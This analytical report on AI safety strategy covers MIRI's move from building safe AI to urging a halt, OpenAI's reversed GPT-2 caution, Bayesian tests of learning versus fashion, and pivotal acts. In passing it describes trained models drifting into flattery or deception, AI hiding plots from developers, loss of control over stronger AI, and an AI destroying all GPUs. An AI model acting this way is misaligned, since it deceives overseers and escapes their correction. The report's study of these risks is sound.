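# Abandoned and reversed strategies in AI safety: evidence, argument or fashion?

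## Who made AI safety strategy, and what it was for

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. It began around 2000 with a handful of people writing to one another online, and it now employs researchers in universities, nonprofits, governments and the companies that build the most capable systems. Besides doing technical work, these people have argued about strategy: who should build powerful AI, how fast, how openly, and whether anyone should build it at all. They have since dropped or reversed several of their answers. An institute that once planned to build the first safe AI now asks governments to stop everyone from building powerful AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a language model called GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls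 that fear a "misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (2026).

### General intelligence, superintelligence and the alignment problem

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind, unlike a chess program, which has only one skill. People disagree about exactly what counts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the strength of their mental abilities. The paper proposes testing for this much as psychologists test people, with tasks in ten equally weighted areas of ability, from reasoning to long-term memory. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI could pass the psychological tests but lack the specialist know-how that most paid work requires,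 so it would be AGI under the first definition but not the second. When someone recommends doing something "before AGI", the deadline therefore depends on which definition they use.

Superintelligence is further off. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use the word for an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. One route to it would be to automate AI research. If an AI could develop better AI entirely without humans, its successors might improve quickly and keep improving. People call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI *takeoff*, and describe it as fast or slow according to how long it takes and how smooth it is.

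The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing in their aims line by line, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model that has learned to please its graders may behave the same as one that has learned the intended aim in every test the developers think to run. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, warns that superficial attempts at alignment can yield flattery or deception instead. This is a nuisance in a weak system, because the developers can try again, but they may not get another chance with a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

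METR fears that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people and whose goals conflict with human ones. METR notes that most people do not want this, but that it could happen anyway if decision-makers fail to see the danger coming, or see it and fail to act together. The second possibility is why strategy exists as a subject separate from engineering. A sound alignment method does little good if the first developer to need it has never heard of it or is in too much of a hurry to use it.

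Loss of control has driven most AI safety strategies, but other dangers are relevant to some of them, especially to decisions about what to publish. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid might arrive before AGI.

### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its purpose. Because alignment research is defined by its aim and capabilities research by its effect, a single project can be both. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, which brings in money for the next model.

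Some developers distrust the distinction between safety and capabilities for that reason. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) calls discussing the two separately a "false dichotomy", arguing that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Yet it also says the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise, which makes sense only if someone can tell the two apart well enough to measure each.

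In at least some cases, researchers can measure whether a method improves safety in particular or just general ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends estimating how much a new method improves each, and then checking whether the balance between them has shifted. It calls an unintended gain in general ability a "capabilities externality". One of its examples is anomaly detection, a model's capacity to notice unusual inputs. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at this, so a higher score may only reflect a better model overall. But some methods raise the score without changing accuracy much, and these improve safety in particular.

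*Safetywashing* (2024) describes how a company can take credit for caution by reporting a better score on a "safety" benchmark, when nobody has checked whether the score would have risen with general ability anyway. It proposes designing benchmarks whose scores do not simply follow capabilities, and claiming improved safety only when scores improve by more than capabilities alone would explain. The same problem affects the many strategies that rest on the hope that alignment research will be far enough along by the time capabilities research makes it indispensable. People pursuing them cannot judge whether they are working without knowing which of the two kinds of research they are advancing.

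### What a strategy consists of

In this report, a strategy combines a claim about how AI will develop with a recommendation about what to do. OpenAI's Charter, for example, claims that the late stage of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. The recommendation is OpenAI's own commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It also assumes, without argument, that OpenAI would recognise such a project and agree that its rival's values were good enough.

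Larger strategies have more parts. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a researcher looking back on the field, reconstructs "the plan" as its author understood it in the middle of 2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, chiefly by getting AI companies to promise in advance that they would hold back under certain conditions.
2. Build AI that is strong enough to help with research and weak enough to control. The control techniques could be makeshift, so long as they worked on models able to double or triple the pace of research.
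3. Turn the AI's labour into technical and political solutions before superintelligence arrives. By the essay's account this step got the least thought, and many hoped to improvise it.

The strategy assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, though there might be political will for conditional promises. It also assumed that human researchers could not solve alignment in time without AI help, that fairly weak systems would be useful, and that people could state the open problems precisely enough to hand them over to those systems. The practical advice that followed was to invest heavily in the AI company Anthropic, train people to test models for dangerous abilities, and develop alignment and control techniques on existing models.

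The plan depends heavily on the first assumption. In December 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on alignment for longer than anyone, rejected the conclusion drawn from it. MIRI (2024) wrote that an "extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend work on the most advanced AI, and it put its effort into persuading policymakers and the public. People who think a halt is impossible will see this as a waste of scarce effort, while those who think alignment cannot be solved in time, even with AI help, will expect the three-step plan to end in catastrophe anyway.

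Stating the claim and the recommendation separately is useful because people can give up one and keep the other. A researcher may still believe that takeoff will be fast but lose hope in the plan based on that belief, or may drop the belief and quietly find a new justification for the plan.

### The organisations and the forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The Berkeley nonprofit has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. MIRI says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In tax filings quoted in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It has changed plans several times.

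Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the prospects of civilisation. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the institute's staff wrote early papers on races between AI developers and on the effects of openness. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

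Open Philanthropy supplied much of the money, and began funding AI safety in 2015. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the events that matter here happened under the old name.

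Three companies matter here because people worried about AI helped found them or went to work for them. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of making AI benefit humanity as a whole. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a safety policy in 2023 with a conditional pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if a model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards exist.

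METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. It announced its new name and independence in December 2023. METR developed an early version of the idea that a company should tie its safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and many developers have since adopted such policies. It takes no funding from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for its research.

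These bodies have always been close, and people moved between them. The companies' interests were always commercial as well as intellectual, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell the technology whose pace of development is in dispute.

The arguments appeared more often on blogs than in journals. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI, written from 2006 on, led to the community site LessWrong. The Alignment Forum, for more technical work, grew out of LessWrong, and the Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. Posts on all these sites carry a date and a name or pseudonym, with objections directly underneath. They give historians a detailed record of the arguments, but people also settled a good deal in offices and private documents that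 leave no such record.

### The positions in order of date

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute (later MIRI) | Accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI |
| About 2003 | Singularity Institute | Work out how to make such an AI safe, then build it |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, against Hanson | A single AI could improve itself suddenly and outrun the rest of the world |
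| 2014 | Bostrom | Takeoff will probably be explosive, and one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else |
| 2017 | MIRI | Help a careful project to build a limited AI for a pivotal act, a deliberate good action large enough to end the immediate danger |
| February 2018 | Christiano | Takeoff will probably be slow |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Assist a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI; expect to publish less |
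| November 2018 | MIRI | Keep most new research private by default |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Withhold the full GPT-2 model, which it released that November |
| February 2023 | Many at OpenAI | AGI is safest if it comes early and takeoff is slow, since waiting builds up a hardware overhang, computing power not yet used for the strongest AI |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Pause the training of the most powerful models for six months |
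| September 2023 | METR (then ARC Evals) and Anthropic | Developers should make conditional pause commitments |
| 2023–2024 | MIRI | Governments should agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI |
| April 2026 | Altman | The worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced |

### Whose positions they were

The AI safety community was never unanimous about any of these views, though writers often describe it as having held them in turn. From the start, Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's view that takeoff would be sudden. When *Have we already lost?* presented its three steps as the plan of 2024, a reader replied that this was "the Constellation Plan", after a Berkeley research centre that houses several safety groups, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive. The essay describes the plan only as its author understood it. There was also disagreement within organisations. When MIRI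 put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023, Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, publicly dissented, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

The claim that "the field" abandoned a strategy can be true in several largely unrelated ways. The people who proposed the strategy may have changed their minds, kept their view but lost their audience, or been outnumbered by newcomers who never held it. Only a change of mind is a full reversal, and showing one requires naming a person or organization that held the position at one date and a different position later.

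## How to tell learning from a change of fashion

Once we know that someone has changed position, we need to find out why. Suppose a researcher advised AI companies in 2022 to keep a certain kind of model private, and in 2026 advises them to release such models openly. Both statements are on record, but at least five different histories could explain the change.

### Five causes of a reversal

She may have seen new evidence that the harm was smaller than she had predicted, after other companies released similar models and investigators studied what criminals did with them. Or a colleague may have given her a new argument, that the people who defend computer networks need the same models as the attackers and gain more from them. She already knew every fact in this argument but had never put them together. In both cases she has learned, because evidence and argument bear on whether her old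 view was true.

Perhaps circumstances changed but her belief did not. A rival abroad published an equivalent model, so withholding one no longer keeps it from anybody. She still thinks such models are dangerous, and would give her old advice again if the rival's model vanished. She has learned only about the rival, so a historian would be wrong to list her among the people who came to think the danger was exaggerated.

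Self-interest is another possibility. She may have taken a job at a company that sells these models, where she hears the case for release every day from people she likes. This need not feel like a bribe to her. Or the people she respects may have come to support open release one after another, and she followed without hearing any relevant evidence or argument. That is fashion: a change of view caused by seeing what others believe, beyond the information their belief carries. The definition excludes that information because other people's opinions are often good evidence. If her colleagues have seen data on misuse that she has not, she would be foolish to ignore their agreement. But their agreement counts as roughly one opinion if ten of them all took their view from the same eleventh person.

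Her public statement might be the same in all five cases, so a historian has to look for other traces.

| Cause | What changed | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Her belief | A dated result that she cites and other people can check |
| New argument | Her belief | Premises that someone can write down, and that also move people with nothing to gain |
| Changed circumstances | Her options | She still affirms the old danger, and would give the old advice in the old situation |
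| Self-interest | Her incentives | The change follows a new job, investment or funder, and people with the opposite interest did not make it |
| Fashion | Her company, or its opinions | She moves when her peers move, and her reasons come later or differ from theirs |

Historians of science make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, separated "internal" history, which explains a change of theory as a reasonable response to a problem, from "external" history, which has to appeal to psychology or politics. His example of external history is the disappearance of Mendelian genetics from the Soviet Union, which happened because Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, dominated Soviet biology and persecuted geneticists, not because they had found a better theory. Such cases also call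 for care with the word "belief", since a frightened geneticist could stop defending Mendel while still thinking him right.

Reasons and interests are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Descartes proposed that a fluid whirls the planets round the sun. As the encyclopedia explains, this is a fairly reasonable answer to the question of how the heavens move. It is a much better answer if one must also avoid contradicting the Church, because on his definition of motion the earth, at rest in its fluid, does not move. A strategist at an AI company may be in a similar position. Her advice may be a poor answer to "What would be safest?" but a good answer to "What would be safest for a company that has to stay in business?" One needs to know which question she was answering, and whether she told her readers, before deciding that self-interest has corrupted her reasoning.

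### Why a reversed recommendation is a poor measure

A count of reversals doesn't show how much people changed their minds, because advice is usually yes or no, while belief comes in degrees. Suppose a researcher recommends release whenever she thinks it more likely than not to do more good than harm. Her advice flips if her probability rises from 48% to 52%, but stays the same if it then rises to 95%, a much larger change.

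Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, shows how much larger. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. In the form given by Arbital's *Bayes' rule*,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Going from 48% to 52% confidence in a claim takes very weak evidence, with a ratio of about 1.17, while going from 52% to 95% takes a ratio of about 17.5.

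Strong evidence can also leave a recommendation unchanged. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test is positive for 99% of those who are ill and 2% of those who are well, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50. Prior odds of about 1 to 200 become posterior odds of about 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. A doctor who treats only patients who are probably ill would not treat this patient either before or after the positive result, even though it raises the odds of illness about fiftyfold.

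The threshold for taking a precaution can also move. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the burden of the precaution. If the harm is ten times as large as the burden, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 10%. If the burden triples, it is worth taking only above 30%. Someone who has thought the harm 20% likely throughout must then withdraw her recommendation because of changed circumstances, without having revised her view of the harm.

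Bayes' rule also shows how much weight others should give to an interested party's change of view. Suppose a company's chief executive announces that its new model is safe. If he would have said so 98% of the time about a safe model and 90% of the time about a dangerous one, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, and listeners should barely change their minds on the announcement alone. They would learn a good deal from the same announcement by a competitor. The executive may still be sincere and his argument may be sound, since a motive is a reason to check an argument but does not refute it.

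Numerical forecasts published in advance are a better record than recommendations, and AI strategists have occasionally made them. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, and Christiano's early 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Since this was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, a gold medal would favor his view over Christiano's by a factor of at least 2. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3.

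AI won the gold, and the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model got one at the latest olympiad. A count of reversed recommendations might well miss the change that Christiano promised, because 25% and 40% are both below 50%. This is still about as clear a case of planned learning as the field has, because he said what he believed, what would change his mind, and by how much.

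### How far a rational believer should move

Most people who change their minds about AI do not say how much weight they gave each piece of news, and outsiders cannot easily work it out. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test that needs only the sequence of a person's probabilities.

The two economists define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at 90% and to zero at 0% or 100%. They show that a rational believer's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, so if she keeps changing her mind, she should, on average, become more certain.

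The proof starts with a single step, in which a belief moves from p to q. The movement is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational believer cannot expect her next probability to be higher or lower than her present one. If she expected tomorrow's news to take her from 50% to 60%, she should be at 60% today. So p − q is zero on average, and since she already knows p, the product is zero on average too. Adding up the steps gives the result for a period of any length.

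Suppose one person's probability that AI progress will be sudden goes 50%, 70%, 50%, 70%, 50%. Each of the four changes is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so the total movement is 0.16, but she ends as uncertain as she began. A second person goes straight from 50% to 90%. The movement is 0.4 squared, which is also 0.16, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09.

The first path looks like fashion and the second like learning, but neither appearance proves anything. Movement and the fall in uncertainty need to be equal only on average, over all the paths a rational believer might take, and some of those paths return to the starting belief. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a rational believer starts at 50% and receives two independent signals, each right 75% of the time. If the signals disagree, which happens with probability 3/8, she moves to 75% or 25% and then back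 to 50%, with movement of 0.125 and no fall in uncertainty. If they agree, she ends at 90% or 10%, with movement of only 0.085 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.16. When the two cases are weighted by their probabilities, movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.1.

One person's beliefs would have to swing many times before an observer could call her irrational. If she is rational and starts at 50% on a question whose answer will eventually be known, her expected movement over the whole path is 0.25. Movement can never be negative, so it can exceed 5 at most one time in twenty, or the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 and then 2.07 with more careful proofs, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is near 1.31. A movement of 0.16 is far below all of these. At 0.04 a swing, our first believer would need 33 swings between 50% and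 70% to pass even the lowest cutoff.

The second path has a different weakness. When p is 50%, the term 2p − 1 is zero, so *any* single step from 50% balances exactly. Someone who jumped to 90% because of a dream would pass, and so would someone who reasoned correctly from mistaken assumptions about the world or who missed half of the evidence.

The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, revising their probabilities over time. Overall, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Volunteers who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, which suggests a lasting trait. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in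 betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. Anyone who follows AI sees weak signals nearly every week, such as a new model or an alarming anecdote. If AI strategists resemble the people in these studies, they probably change their views too often in ordinary times and too little when something decisive happens.

Nobody can check this properly, because few strategists have published a series of probabilities on one question. Many give dates instead, which are harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, there is some process that would make a rational person likely to produce it. So a forecaster could be rational even if she moves her expected date for AGI from 2060 to 2035 one year and to 2050 the next. To judge her, one would also need to know how widely she spread her probability around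 each date.

### Learning from an argument alone

Learning is usually understood as a response to new observations, but many reversals in AI strategy involved none. People changed their minds after reading an essay, although the world had not changed. Whether this can count as learning is an old problem for Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who take Bayes' rule as the model of good reasoning.

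The statistician I. J. Good thought that people can clearly learn from argument without new evidence. He called a probability "dynamic" if it changes through thinking alone, and his favourite illustration was chess. Everything relevant to who will win with best play is already on the board, yet a player who has noticed only that White is a pawn ahead will revise her estimate after ten minutes' analysis, and she is right to do so. The ideal reasoner of probability theory would learn nothing from that analysis because she sees every consequence of her beliefs at once. Real people miss some consequences, so they can learn when someone points one out.

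Glymour (1980) points out in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that, by the letter of Bayes' rule, old evidence cannot support a new theory, which, as he says, is absurd. Evidence that is already certain has a probability of 1 whether the theory is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds on the theory should not change. Yet in 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained why the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves forward faster than Newton's theory allows. Physicists found this argument very forceful, even though astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century.

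One reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have seemed before anyone knew it. This works for a coin, where there is an obvious moment before the toss. Glymour objects that there is no such moment for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Leverrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially larger figure around 1890. Both used an approximation that might have been a mathematical mistake, and this doubt remained until Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's value by another method in 1912. Belief in the anomaly grew over decades, so there is no single earlier probability to use.

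Glymour accepts, in a sense, the reply that physicists did learn something in 1915, namely that the theory explains the anomaly. They already had the evidence, but its connection to the theory was new. He doubts that this connection is merely logical entailment, and philosophers still dispute how to fit it into probability theory. Daniel Garber extended the Bayesian framework to cover people who are not perfect logicians, while Colin Howson argues that such extensions cannot solve the problem and that the classical theory can. The dispute is not crucial for judging reversals, because both sides can agree that Einstein's readers had good reason to change their minds.

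A strategist who reverses her view without new data may still have learned something, but she can say "I was persuaded by an argument" in almost any circumstances. Glymour remarks that someone who offers an argument is trying to persuade anyone who knows the premises. If he wanted to rely on people's respect for his opinion, he could just state the opinion. So an argument strong enough to explain a reversal should also persuade strangers. If it persuaded only people who already admired its author or worked nearby, then admiration or proximity partly explains the reversal.

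### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Arguments can also keep a failed view going, since an ingenious person can reconcile nearly any theory with nearly any fact. Lakatos tried to say when doing so is legitimate. He put little weight on degrees of belief and even less on consensus. Lakatos (1970) wrote in *Science as Successful Prediction* that truth lies in power if the only way to judge a theory is by "the number, faith and vocal energy of its supporters".

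Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a hard core of central claims and a surrounding layer of auxiliary assumptions that connect the core with observations. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change an assumption. For example, an astronomer who saw a planet stray from its Newtonian path would look for another body that might be pulling on it rather than discard Newton's theory. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the resulting series of theories was progressive. A series is progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, one that was improbable or even impossible given previous knowledge, and if some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating.

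Newton's programme passed partly because Edmond Halley used it to correctly predict the return of a comet. Lakatos's favourite example of a programme that failed was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they came up with an explanation, as they later did for the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague. Lakatos thought they had devised all these explanations after the event to protect the theory from the facts.

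The same criterion applies to claims about AI. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that language models would be plotting against their developers by 2023, and 2023 passed without any sign of it. He might say that plotting requires longer planning than those models could manage, and that it will appear in models able to work alone for a week. This is a new prediction that could turn out false. Or he might say that the models are already plotting but hide it too well to be noticed. That might be true, but no observation could count against it, and he would have learned nothing from the absence of any sign of plotting.

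Some of Lakatos's other views are harder to apply to AI strategy. He held that no experiment refutes a theory until a better theory exists, and that it may take indefinitely long to find out whether a theory's novel predictions hold. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly in the sky as the earth goes round the sun. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries later, but they had rightly accepted the theory long before then. So keeping a strategy despite awkward evidence is not always a failure to learn. But a government deciding what to do about AI cannot wait three centuries, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so the useful predictions from an AI strategy are about the stages before the disaster.

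A strategy combines a claim about how AI will develop with a recommendation. Only the claim makes predictions, so only the claim can be progressive in Lakatos's sense. Someone can keep defending the same recommendation with one respectable justification after another, and the only sign of trouble will be that the justifications keep changing.

### What medicine has and AI strategy lacks

Doctors also recommend practices for plausible reasons and later stop, but they have a far better way of finding out whether they were wrong. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40.2%), the practice turned out no better than a lesser therapy, which the paper calls a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed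 the practice, and the remaining 79 did neither.

Among the established practices tested in the journal, slightly more failed than passed. These figures do not mean that 40% of medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody has begun to doubt, and a prominent journal may prefer surprising results. The practices that failed had been used by trained doctors who had sensible-sounding explanations of why they worked.

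A good medical trial settles whether a treatment works by comparing patients who get it with patients who don't, assigned at random to make the groups as similar as chance allows. When doctors then drop the treatment, a historian can identify the result that persuaded them and its date. Incentives and fashion influence doctors too, and some keep prescribing what they are used to, but their critics can cite the trial.

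AI strategies such as a pause in development can't be tested in randomized trials, because there is only one world to try them in. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019, and no catastrophe followed its release. But we can't observe what would have happened if the company had published everything on the first day, so we don't know whether the delay achieved anything. People who thought it prudent and people who thought it silly therefore have no result that would settle their disagreement.

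This harms good strategies as well as bad ones. Trials gave doctors more reason to keep using the 138 reaffirmed practices. A sound AI strategy never gets that kind of support. People may abandon it because it has become dull or because its best-known advocate has moved on, and no result will persuade them to return.

The parts of a strategy are often easier to test than the whole. Anyone can check whether an AI won gold at an olympiad by a given year. Researchers can measure whether a safety technique adds anything beyond the effects of general ability. Economists can check whether chip supplies, prices or research output changed as a strategist predicted. Such evidence bears on the claim about how AI will develop, but usually leaves room for dispute over what to do. Because it is much weaker than a trial and is the only evidence available, it is more important to question each reversal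 carefully.

### The five questions

The same five questions apply to every reversal in the following sections. A change of view can do well on one question and badly on another, and the answers do not add up to a score.

1. Was the old view stated, dated and testable? If nobody wrote it down, people will remember it as more foolish or more sensible than it was, depending on what they now believe. A probability with a deadline is best. "AI could be dangerous soon" is too vague for any event to contradict.

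2. What did people see or argue in between? There should be a particular result or argument, and it should bear on the claim that they gave up. If they still hold the claim and only their options have changed, circumstances explain the reversal. If they can name nothing at all, self-interest and fashion become likelier.

3. Could they have known it earlier? Nobody could have used Mercury's orbit to support general relativity before there was a general relativity. But if an argument had been in print for ten years, and people accepted it only in the month when their friends did, the argument does not explain the timing. An early warning that most people ignored also shows that somebody could have got there sooner.

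4. Who moved, and what did they stand to gain? Sometimes the same people changed their minds, and sometimes new people with other views took their places. Among those who did change, the ones who lost money, status or friends by it are the more convincing witnesses. A gain does not show that the new view is wrong, but it does mean that the reasons have to stand up without help from the person giving them.

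5. Does the new view predict anything? A person who has learned how some part of the world works should be able to say what will happen next, and ideally something that the old view made unlikely. If the new view only accounts for what everyone has already seen, it may be the next one to go.

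## Building the first safe AI and using it to stop the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky and several colleagues at MIRI thought that whoever built the first safe AI would have to use it to end the danger from everyone else's, because building a safe AI in one laboratory would not stop another from building an unsafe one. They called such a step a pivotal act. MIRI has since lost hope that anyone will build a suitable AI in time, and it now asks governments to stop unsafe AI instead. This change is easier to follow than most because the same few people have written about their plans since 2001, though they kept their thinking private during some of the most interesting years.

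### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. (Arbital is a website of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky developed many of his ideas about alignment.) The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale. Researchers once used "pivotal" for both, which left them without a word for winning. By late 2021 they were reserving it for good events that settle the outcome or greatly improve the odds.

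The billion-year test is strange, but it is meant to exclude almost everything. Curing cancer fails because it would save millions of people without making a superintelligence any safer. Making a billion dollars on the stock market also fails. Raising human intelligence until the best minds are well beyond anyone alive today would pass. So would using a limited AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, or having one copy fifty researchers' minds into software and run them 10,000 times faster. The copied researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but each would do about 27 years of thinking a day instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed. The best strategy after such an event would be completely different from the best strategy before it.

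Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are safe and black aces are lethal. The dealing continues until an ace appears, so the risk remains even if most customers only want voice assistants, because selling those takes no aces out of the deck. A card would be pivotal if it changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red, but not if it slowed the dealing by 1% or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%. Arbital still calls the card that adds one percentage point highly desirable. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of survival saves 80 million lives on average, so many actions are worth taking even though they aren't pivotal.

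Arbital treats "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one that people will be tempted to stretch and shouldn't. Suppose researchers confine an AI so thoroughly that it can only report whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. This AI is very safe, but nobody knows how to save the world with it. Its designers may still call it pivotal because it would advance mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment. Perhaps it does, but mathematics advances for many other reasons, so this AI would hardly change the chances of a good outcome.

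Money makes the temptation worse. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on unemployment among truck drivers, which he is sure he can finish. He argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each link is possible, but the applicant has used the importance of one problem to raise money for another, which Arbital calls a bait and switch.

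A pivotal act need not be a takeover, and seizing the world for one's own ends would not count as one. A treatment that made people far more intelligent would count. Preventing every rival superintelligence is harder to distinguish from a takeover, since whoever does it must control what other people do with their own computers. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that she once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and that her colleagues told her it had to be much bigger than that.

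### The argument for planning one

People have mostly argued about one kind of pivotal act, which is to stop all other AGI projects. The case for planning it goes like this:

1. An unsafe AGI could kill everyone.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group must use its AGI to stop the other projects.

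The conclusion follows from these two premises only if nobody else would stop the other projects in time, the first group's AI is strong enough to stop them, and an AI that strong can still be safe. Many at MIRI expected AI to improve so suddenly that the first group would be far ahead of everyone else. As Taylor remembers it, they thought this group could make its AI much less efficient for the sake of safety and still have more power than it needed.

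The last two requirements are hard to meet together. People had looked for a task that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, and that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no such task exists. He reasoned that stopping other capable people from building AGI takes a great deal of power because they would resist, and that if a weak AI were enough, people could probably do it without AI, which they cannot. His usual example of the power required was an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train models. He said he did not recommend this and had chosen it as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

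If Yudkowsky is right, the plan depends on a dangerous AI working properly the first time anyone uses it for something serious. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch agreed with him that no weak AI could carry out the plan, and thought this was a good reason for no single group to attempt it.

### Critch's objections and the replies

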